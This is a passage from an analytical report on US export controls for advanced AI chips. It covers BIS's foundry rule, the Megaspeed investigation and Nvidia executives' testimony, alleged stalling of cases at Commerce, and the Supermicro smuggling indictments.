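| Authorised designer | A firm with its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and no parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Performance is below the restricted level | Yes |
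| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it does the work outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | The package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No |
| Packaging by an approved firm | One of 24 listed packagers, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC itself | The package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No |

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Authorised status was meant to be temporary. After a deadline, a designer could keep it only by applying for approved status, and then for at most 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

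The quarterly reports cover restricted or presumed-restricted chips made for authorised designers. For each designer, the foundry gives a name, address and contact, the products and the quantity sold. It also attaches a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, whether the quantity is out of proportion to the company's size, and whether it shares senior managers with a party on a US government screening list. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

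The form's question about quantity might have exposed Sophgo, but foundries have to fill in the form only for authorised designers, and a Chinese company cannot be one. BIS gets regular reports about designers in Taiwan and allied countries, but none about a Chinese designer whose chips pass the transistor-count test.

### One order under the rule

Suppose in mid-2025 a fictional two-year-old firm in Singapore, Larkfield Silicon, asks TSMC for 300,000 dies on a 7-nanometre process. Larkfield calls them video processors and supplies a datasheet listing their performance as well below the limit.

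TSMC must presume that the chip is restricted, because the process is finer than 16 nanometres. It can't rely on the datasheet, because Larkfield is not an approved designer and firms from Singapore can't be authorised. TSMC therefore estimates the number of transistors. It multiplies the die's area, 400 square millimetres, by the highest density the process allows, about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, and gets a maximum of 36 billion. Real designs rarely reach the maximum, and the rule allows TSMC to make a closer estimate from the layout file, which comes to 28 billion.

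The limit applies to the whole package, however, so TSMC needs to know what will go into it. If TSMC puts one die in each package at its own plant in Taiwan, it can attest to 28 billion transistors and ship without a licence. But Larkfield may want bare dies sent to a packager in Malaysia that isn't on BIS's list. That packager could put two dies in one package, for a total of 56 billion, and no one authorised under the rule could attest to a lower count. TSMC would have to treat the dies as restricted. Sophgo's order would probably have failed on this point too, because its dies allegedly ended up in a multi-die package that Huawei controlled.

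If TSMC treated the dies as restricted, it should have had to apply for a licence to send them to Malaysia. But the foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had by then said it would not enforce. So TSMC could correctly presume that Larkfield's dies were restricted and still send them to Malaysia without a licence, unless it knew that they were bound for China or that a Chinese company was behind the order, which are facts a front company is set up to hide.

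### Whether BIS has enforced it

Members of Congress from both parties saw this gap. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told BIS in a letter of 17 July 2026 that the loophole "remains open today" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that a manufacturer would break US rules by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. Warren wanted to know whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, which would apply even if the foundry had been fooled. Six days later, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) announced that she had invoked the Export Control Reform Act to demand documents, citing Kessler's failure to confirm that BIS was enforcing the requirement.

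John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule was still in effect, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). Alper, reporting on the letter, also traced the uncertainty to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS could have settled the matter earlier, in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The think tank FDD (2026) noted that the guidance did not mention renewed enforcement of chip producers' duty to check where their orders go.

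BIS had not abandoned the foundry rule, though. In April 2026 it extended the designers' deadline and predicted that the extra time would produce 20 more approved designers. By the end of November 2026, seven quarterly reports had fallen due. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether foundries filed them or whether BIS acted on them. There is no publicly known penalty for breaking the rule.

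The new licence requirements of November 2026, which cover Malaysia and Singapore, closed part of the gap. Morrison Foerster explains that, for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, the ways to rebut the presumption now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If Larkfield turned out to have a parent in Shanghai, a count of 28 billion transistors might no longer be enough to rebut the presumption.

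TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) cites sources who said the company would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. Most Chinese designers would be limited to the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC was also holding some orders from designers outside China for review.

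This is the best public evidence that a foundry follows the rule when it believes BIS is serious. It also shows the drawback of a rule based on simple measurements. Very few 16- and 14-nanometre chips could be useful for training an AI model, but makers of phones, televisions and cars still use them, and Morales (2026) warns in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that supplies for all three are at risk.

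### What a foundry gains by reporting

BIS's penalty guidelines generally halve the starting penalty for a company that discloses its own violation. To get the full reduction, the company must report the violation before the government has learned of it from another source and begun to investigate. Bosch, which reported itself, paid half the value of the sales at issue, while Applied Materials paid the maximum, which is twice the value. The two cases also differ in ways other than who reported them.

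For TSMC, the maximum penalty on $500 million of wafers would be $1 billion, the same as the penalty in the press reports. If BIS gave full credit for disclosure, its starting figure would be at most $500 million in a serious case and $250 million in a less serious one. TSMC could therefore save hundreds of millions of dollars if its notice qualifies as a voluntary self-disclosure.

Halving the penalty is a weak incentive to report for a company that expects not to be caught. If reporting means paying half the fine for certain, and silence means paying all of it only if caught, silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. Epoch AI's median guess is that only a quarter of chip diversion ever becomes known. Companies do have other reasons to report. BIS often closes minor disclosures without a fine, and it treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant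 violation as grounds for a heavier one. Employees may also reveal the violation. TSMC could expect the government to find out regardless, because TechInsights was about to publish. TSMC's prompt notice is therefore weak evidence of what a foundry would do if it alone had noticed the resemblance.

Larger fines make the discount for self-reporting worth more, but they also make confessing more expensive. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said jointly that export-control penalties had increased eighteen-fold over the Biden administration. Companies will look at how BIS treats TSMC. A penalty near the maximum would suggest that reporting does little to reduce a fine, while a token penalty would suggest that a foundry can make millions of dies for a doubtful customer with little consequence.

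Losing the customer probably mattered least to TSMC. Its revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, so even $500 million of orders in a single year would have been well under 1% of its sales. A smaller foundry that depended on a few Chinese designers would have far more to lose by asking where its dies were going.

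## The Megaspeed investigation and Nvidia's role in it

TSMC told the US government about its suspect customer before the news broke. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath that Nvidia stopped selling to a suspect customer, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, but did not tell the government. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped get advanced Nvidia chips into China. As of 8 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

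Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends heavily on this case and would need revising if the allegations against Megaspeed proved false. The evidence about how a chip designer deals with its regulator is better than usual, because members of Congress questioned two Nvidia executives under oath. Most of the evidence about what happened inside the government comes from anonymous officials, so it is weaker.

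### The departments' account

On 17 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice issued a joint statement meant to correct "inaccurate information" in the press, but did not specify which reports were wrong. According to the departments, Commerce officials monitoring for chip diversion noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

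Teter has since told two House committees that US authorities asked for records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He did not identify which authority. Nvidia therefore had a reason to look closely at Megaspeed months before BIS made its broader request.

BIS needed to ask about indirect sales because server makers sell most of Nvidia's hardware. The departments have not said whether BIS also asked the server makers for their delivery records.

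The departments have not published the results of the June check either. In Singapore, agents could examine Megaspeed's paperwork and question its managers, but to confirm that the chips were where they should be, someone had to count them in person. Megaspeed also had facilities in Malaysia, and the departments do not mention a visit there.

### June or October?

Teter testified that Nvidia staff went to the Malaysian facilities to check on the equipment, but Megaspeed would not let them open the crates. He then ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed. He was "certain" that this was in October 2025 and unsure of anything earlier, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), a close reading of the 183-page transcript. The two departments date the block to four months earlier, and Jensen Huang's own evidence adds to the confusion about the date.

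| Account | When Nvidia blocked Megaspeed | Reason for the block | What Huang knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The departments, 17 November 2026 | June 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| Huang to the House, 1 December | Did not know | Did not recall knowing it | At first said nobody had told him, then that he learned of the block "at some point" |
| Teter to the House, 2 December | October 2025 | Megaspeed would not let staff open crates | Teter told him "right away" and he accepted it |
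| Huang to the Senate, 3 December | Did not recall when he heard | Megaspeed would not let Nvidia look at some boxes | Heard of the block from Teter, but learned the reason only after his House interview |

If Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, it acted within weeks of BIS's request for records. If it stopped in October, Megaspeed remained an approved customer for about five months after that request and about four months after US agents questioned its chief executive. Both dates could be correct if Nvidia held up some orders in June and imposed a full block in October, but neither Nvidia nor the departments have said this happened. Nvidia's shipping records would show what it sold to Megaspeed in those months, and BIS could demand them if it does not already have them.

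Huang and Teter disagree mainly about whether Huang learned the reason for the block at the time. Sharpe Research points out that Teter never said outright that he gave Huang the reason, and that he twice cited legal privilege. Teter also said that Huang sometimes didn't know things Teter thought he knew. The testimony therefore doesn't show that either man lied.

Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which would make the date less important. Nvidia could still refuse a deal if it saw Megaspeed's name, but a server maker that already had chips in stock and had received no warning from Nvidia or BIS would have had no particular reason to refuse.

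### Teter's approach to the investigators

In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents working on the case and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about it. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his messages to Kessler. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, recounts the New York Times report that revealed the emails. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had told the agents to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. Some officials still thought that the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case.

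Teter testified about how the approach came about. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed a Singaporean government investigation into her. Teter understood that his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days, and shortly afterwards told Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue". Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

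That summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, which has been very critical of Nvidia. But Sharpe Research checked 32 statements by lawmakers about the interview against the transcript. It judged that the transcript confirmed 12 and contradicted none outright, although 14 were inexact or only partly right. Teter's own account therefore supports the central fact, that he spoke to a customer and then asked BIS about its investigation of that customer.

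Company lawyers often talk to investigators, but usually about their own client's conduct. Teter was asking about a case against another company, and Nvidia held sales records that the agents might need as evidence. If an agent had briefed him, Megaspeed might have learned through Nvidia what BIS knew. The agents were right to refuse, and Kessler's reported reply supported them. It is less clear why Kessler had directed Teter to them, though he may just have wanted to pass a lawyer's question to the people responsible for the case.

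The more serious allegation, reported in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), is that investigators were told after Teter's call to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. As of 11 November, the Commerce Department had not said who gave the order. The rule could protect a case by preventing side conversations between Nvidia and individual agents, but it could also let a political appointee delay questions to the company that knew most about the sales. There is no public evidence on whether Kessler ever refused or delayed a request, so it is unclear which effect the rule had.

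A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted "strictly by the book" and was "aggressively enforcing its rules", according to Public Trust Tracker's online file on the case, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. The Justice Department said it does not comment on continuing investigations, though it later put its name to the joint statement.

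### "Cases died inside Commerce"

Later in 2025, according to unnamed sources in The New York Times, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work on Megaspeed and took over the case. This fits the joint statement, in which Justice takes the lead at some point after the June check. Neither account gives a date for the handover, so it is hard to tell whether Teter's approach contributed to it. Agencies often pause a civil case while prosecutors pursue a criminal one, to avoid exposing evidence or interviewing the same witnesses twice. But any officials who feared that the August contact had tainted the investigation would also have had reason to want it moved.

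Other allegations go well beyond Megaspeed. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026), people familiar with the Commerce Department accuse Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials of interfering in investigations of suspicious Nvidia exports. Dozens of these investigations nearly stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official told CBS, adding that staff had not been empowered to enforce the law fully. In an earlier CBS report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick.

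In their joint statement, the departments credit Lutnick with "excellent work" on Megaspeed. They also report that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These charges show that the government did not stop enforcing the rules, but they do not refute the former officials' account. Dozens of other cases could have stalled while those six went ahead, and if investigators took some of their cases to the FBI, any resulting charges would count towards the same total.

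Staff shortages at BIS could explain some of the delays. An investigator waiting for approval may not be able to tell whether a superior is blocking the case or just hasn't read the file. Still, several former employees have described obstruction by senior officials, and the department's general assurances do not address particular cases. The department's records should show when each case stopped, who decided to stop it and why. The congressional committees that oversee export controls can request those records.

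Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has denied that the Justice Department is investigating Lutnick over Nvidia and export controls, according to EconoTimes.

### The long wait for a listing

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after its agents interviewed the company's chief executive. Until then, no seller needed a licence merely because its customer was Megaspeed. Nvidia's private block was in place for at least a year of that time, but it did not bind anyone else.

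Officials disagree about who was responsible for the delay. Public Trust Tracker cites a report that the Treasury had pushed for the government to blacklist Megaspeed. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen", meaning that Commerce draws up the list. Three days later, President Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it" but otherwise defended him. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has also challenged how Commerce handled restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

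Bessent's remark is only part of the answer. Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings, but the other departments on it can also propose additions. There is no public record of when anyone first proposed listing Megaspeed or how the members voted.

Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that BIS was investigating it, because agents had visited its premises. If Commerce held off on listing the company to avoid alerting it, there was probably little secrecy left to protect. BIS also did not have to wait for proof. If the evidence was good enough for a criminal investigation, it may well have met the standard for a listing, but the government has not published it.

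As a quicker alternative, BIS could have sent a red-flag letter to each of the large server makers in mid-2025, without publicly accusing Megaspeed. If it did, no one has disclosed it.

### Singapore's complaint

Singaporean officers joined BIS agents for the June 2025 visit, which gave the Americans access to a company outside the United States. Three months later, Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help with its own investigation. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report cited by Public Trust Tracker. The Justice Department has not publicly explained what it shared or withheld.

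Singapore enforces its own laws, which do not include American export controls. Its inquiry into Alice Huang examined whether declarations might have been inaccurate. Sharpe Research reports that the Ministry of Home Affairs found insufficient evidence of an offence and gave her a stern warning. The ministry also said it had not investigated her for espionage.

American records might have helped, because to show that a declaration about a shipment is false, an investigator needs to know what was shipped and where it went. The US authorities had asked Nvidia for its sales records months before Singapore asked for help, and they could get more from server makers with offices in the United States. These records might not have proved an offence, and might equally have shown that the declarations were accurate.

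American prosecutors also have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Evidence given to a foreign government may reach the suspect, and grand jury secrecy rules can restrict what they share. But the United States needs Singapore's cooperation far more than Singapore needs to enforce American rules, because BIS cannot compel anyone there to open a warehouse. If Singapore's officials believe they get little in return, the next joint inspection may be harder to arrange.

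### How Nvidia screened its customer

Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Teter told the House committees that Nvidia's checks "did not find any red flags", and that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had caused concern, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

A new cloud company has little to sell until it has chips to rent out, so a lack of revenue is not suspicious in itself. But it should make a seller ask who is paying for the chips and who has agreed to rent them. Ownership mattered more, because from November 2023 Nvidia would have needed a licence if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Teter's testimony shows that Nvidia's checks let a company with no revenue become a customer without anyone treating this as a warning sign, though it doesn't show that Nvidia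 was wrong about who owned Megaspeed.

Once Nvidia had sold its chips, it relied largely on customers to follow the rules. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion and explained that buyers wanted to keep getting Nvidia's products "and so they monitor themselves very carefully", as Nellis of Reuters reports. BIS asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed that same month. The request did not prove that any chips had been diverted, and Huang may not have known about it when he spoke. But Nvidia had already received a request about Megaspeed in late 2024, so someone at the company knew that the government had questions about this buyer.

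In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's assurance had misled officials and influenced their decision to license Nvidia's sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). They argued that press reports available at the time contradicted Huang. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, they added that Nvidia could not waive or outsource its duty to check customers. They also cited BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or taking steps to avoid bad news about a customer, makes a penalty heavier.

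Nvidia's defence is that it cannot see where its chips go. Teter compared them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks that ended up with the Islamic State group, and said that the products have no built-in tracking. That is a fair point about chips that have passed through several resellers, but the comparison understates what Nvidia can find out before a sale. The chips in the Hao Global case cost about $23,000 each, and buyers order them by the thousand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), Teter also testified that Nvidia had stopped several prospective Supermicro deals after looking into who would buy the servers. Nvidia could evidently investigate its resellers' customers when it chose to, which Toyota does not normally do with its dealers' customers.

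Nvidia's tolerance for missing chips seems to have been high. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, either quoting or paraphrasing Teter, reports that a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips might not have struck him as a sign of smuggling in 2025. Fifty chips fill about six servers and would have cost more than $1 million even at the Hao Global price. A few missing servers can have an innocent explanation, such as a wrong address in a database, but they can also be the first part of a larger shipment, so it makes sense to find out before filling the next order.

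Nobody at Nvidia seems to have been in charge of these decisions overall. Huang told the House that Teter was responsible for export compliance, but then described the responsibility as more widely shared. Teter said that he oversaw the trade-compliance team but was not head of compliance, which he called "a team and companywide effort". When Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, suggested to him that no single person had been in charge, Teter replied, "I think that's right." This helps to explain why Nvidia had no clear answer about when it had cut the customer off, even after receiving two requests for records.

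### What Huang told the Senate

In a House interview on 1 December 2026, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or what checks it had carried out, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He had thought Megaspeed had "good operations". He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

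In his written statement to the senators, Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said recent press reports had raised further questions, and that Nvidia would investigate and cooperate with any government inquiry. When asked whether he knew of any diversion by Megaspeed, Teter answered, "I don't think I know that even today."

Both men were describing what they knew or believed, which is central to any criminal case, although awareness of a "high probability" can be enough. By October 2025 Nvidia had received two requests for records, its executives had discussed Singapore's investigation with Alice Huang, and Megaspeed had refused to open its crates. A prosecutor might argue that these facts should have convinced Nvidia that something was wrong. Nvidia could reply that it stopped selling when Megaspeed refused the inspection, and that an investigation is not evidence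 of guilt. The strength of either argument would depend on what Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed between the first request and the block, and that information is not public.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican chairmen of the two House committees accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. The phrase resembles the legal test for a seller who deliberately avoids the facts, but the chairmen were making a political criticism, and no court or regulator has made such a finding.

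Nvidia has since reorganised its compliance work. Huang told the senators that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that the board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. He also mentioned new software for detecting smuggling. Teter testified that since November Nvidia has blocked sales to companies associated with Alice Huang's network. These measures address some of the weaknesses the hearings exposed, especially the lack of anyone in charge. But Huang did not say whether the new compliance chief could stop a sale over his objection, or whether Nvidia would tell BIS the next time it blocked a customer.

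That second omission matters more for other sellers. A customer's refusal to let its supplier open a crate is a strong warning sign, and BIS was already investigating this customer. If Nvidia had reported the refusal, BIS could have asked Malaysian officials to visit, or warned the server makers. Nvidia has said that it wants to share information with the government, but it did not share this.

### Whose interests got in the way

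Nvidia had an obvious conflict of interest because it earned money from sales to Megaspeed and risked penalties if any of those sales were illegal. It was also a source of evidence about Megaspeed, yet its executives discussed the Singaporean investigation with Megaspeed's chief executive and lawyer. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the two House chairmen ask whether Nvidia was acting on Megaspeed's behalf when it contacted the government. There is also evidence that Nvidia did not simply protect its customer. It blocked sales to Megaspeed even though Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and no list required Nvidia to refuse its business.

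Government officials had a different conflict, because the Commerce Department both promotes and polices American exports, and Nvidia is one of the country's most important exporters. In early 2026, months after Teter had asked about the Megaspeed case, Kessler asked Teter for help with the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reports that Teter also answered questions about the administration's expectation of a share of the revenue from certain sales to China. An official who needs a company's cooperation on one matter may be reluctant to press it on another. A share of licensed sales gives the government a reason to avoid embarrassing Nvidia, but not to tolerate smuggling, which earns the government nothing and could draw customers away from legal sales.

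Personal ties may also have influenced Nvidia's conduct. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, and some US officials allege that she had links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. When lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, he said that one "must consider the possibility". Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. An executive with a personal interest in a customer should normally disclose it and leave decisions about that customer to others. At Nvidia this would have been difficult to enforce, since no one below the chief executive had clear authority over export compliance.

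These conflicts call for different remedies. An independent compliance officer could limit the effect of an executive's personal ties, but would still work for a company that profits from every sale. Outside auditors might reduce that problem, but they could do little if senior officials stopped BIS from acting on their findings. Investigators would therefore also need some protection from the officials who promote exports, such as a rule requiring a record of every contact between a company and a political appointee about an open case.

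### Hearings and inquiries to come

Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December 2026. Senators can ask him who told investigators to go through Kessler, why so many cases stalled and when his department first considered listing Megaspeed. EconoTimes reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is also seeking testimony from Nvidia's board. In November the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened their own inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

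Nvidia's board is conducting an internal investigation. It was still under way on 4 December, when the company told the US securities regulator that it could not file its quarterly report on time. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, describes this as Nvidia's first missed deadline since 2006. Sharpe Research reports that in the same week Nvidia acknowledged weaknesses in its financial-reporting controls and said that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". That admission concerns its accounts, not its export checks. The Justice Department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed continues, and EconoTimes reported on 7 December that inquiries in Singapore were also still active.

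## The Supermicro case and the limits of company audits

On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors accused a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of arranging shipments of Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged smuggling. Prosecutors did not charge Megaspeed. They added Shao to a case they had brought in March against three people connected with Supermicro, the Californian server maker. Supermicro's compliance staff had delayed shipments to the buyer in that case and inspected its premises, but servers allegedly still went to China.

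### The charges

The three people charged in March were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who sat on its board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, each faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Each also faced one count of conspiring to smuggle goods and one of conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years apiece. The indictment does not charge or name Supermicro, but the company has confirmed that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

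Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia that posed as the end user and sent them on to China. They say this company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department gives a figure for diverted goods only for late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China, though press reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. No one involved had a licence for such exports. The defendants are also accused of using false documents and deceiving Supermicro's own inspectors. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker later tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors too.

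The new indictment describes who was allegedly behind some of the orders. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and customers in China. Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involve some of the same servers, smuggling estimates that add the two cases together may count those servers twice.

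Supermicro said in November that Megaspeed was "never a customer" (Duprey, 2026, *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal*). That could be true even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, because the orders would have been in another company's name. A search of Supermicro's customer list for Megaspeed would then have found nothing.

Sun has pleaded guilty (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*), but his plea does not establish the guilt of the others. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed documents from Supermicro, which the lawyer argued could help the defence (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026).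 Chang and Shao are fugitives.

### What a compliance team can check

Before a server maker ships AI servers, its compliance team should establish whether the sale needs a licence, who owns the customer and whether the customer will use the machines itself. The team can check names against government lists and company registers, but for almost everything else it relies on the customer and on its own sales staff. The customer signs a certificate naming the end user and gives evidence that it has a data centre with enough space and power. The sales staff, who know the customer best, explain why it needs so many servers. After delivery, the team can send auditors to check the serial numbers of the machines on site against its files. But the customer controls the site, and an audit only shows what was there on the day.

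A signed certificate is weak evidence on its own, as a separate indictment from March 2026 illustrates. According to the Justice Department, a man named English ordered servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. In February 2024 the chips' manufacturer tried but failed to verify the end user for 600 of the servers, and the sale was never completed. Two months later English allegedly tried to buy 500 more for another Thai company and signed a certificate naming it as the end user. That deal also failed. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* infers from a model number in the court papers that Supermicro probably made the servers. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro of wrongdoing in this case either.

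The review of English's order was useful because a company other than the server maker carried it out. In the Liaw case, Supermicro's own compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the Southeast Asian company bought more, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got holds lifted and undermined the audits. If so, the team knew enough to be suspicious but lacked the authority to stop the sales.

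### When senior staff want the sale

Liaw had founded Supermicro more than three decades earlier with its chief executive, Charles Liang, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. All three sat on the board. The sales at issue were large even for Supermicro, whose revenue was about $22 billion in fiscal 2025. A compliance officer who blocked the sales would have been opposing a founder and director over one of the company's larger customers.

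Executives can influence an audit without giving an improper order. They may decide the compliance team's budget, its members' promotions and how long a shipment can wait. The company's accounts show the cost of a lost order but not the diversions that were prevented. The customer may also try to win over the auditor. According to KION, the indictment alleges that one auditor was enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer during the time he was supposed to be inspecting that buyer.

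In a letter that Supermicro (2026) published in March, Liang called the company a victim of schemes that had fooled both its compliance team and federal authorities. His account is broadly consistent with the indictment, which also describes the team as a target of deception. The company has cut ties with Liaw, Chang and Sun.

In August, Supermicro (2026) announced the results of an investigation by its independent directors. The directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants, who reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme. Several employees in sales, technical support and business development lost their jobs or faced other action for breaking company rules. The board adopted all the directors' recommendations for improving export compliance.

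The finding about current managers doesn't cover Liaw, who had already left. The investigators also found that Supermicro had not "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations, but prosecutors allege indirect sales through a company that hid the real customers. The announcement does not say how many other customers the investigators examined or how they chose them.

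An earlier investigation had also cleared the company. In 2024 a board member led a review of its accounts and exports after its auditor, the accounting firm EY, raised concerns. EY resigned in October, while the review was under way. Gerut reports that the review covered 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or known of any diversion. The alleged smuggling was going on at the time, according to the dates in the court papers. Tech Monitor reports that some of the review's conclusions on exports relied on earlier compliance assessments.

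Eleven transactions is a small sample. If one export in twenty was part of a smuggling scheme and the reviewers picked 11 at random, they would have had about a 57% chance (0.95^11) of missing every suspect sale. Reviewers can improve their chances by choosing large or unusual orders, and Supermicro's may have done so. But even if they picked a suspect order, false paperwork could have made it look legitimate.

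Outside investigators have continued to look into Supermicro's sales. The US securities regulator has subpoenaed documents about its customers. Taiwanese authorities detained four Supermicro employees for questioning over sales to a technology company. Supermicro said it was cooperating, was not a target and had suspended the employees (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro*). In August, days after the board's investigation ended, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to conceal exports of AI servers to China. They reportedly included two Supermicro employees and a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*).

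### What an independent auditor could add

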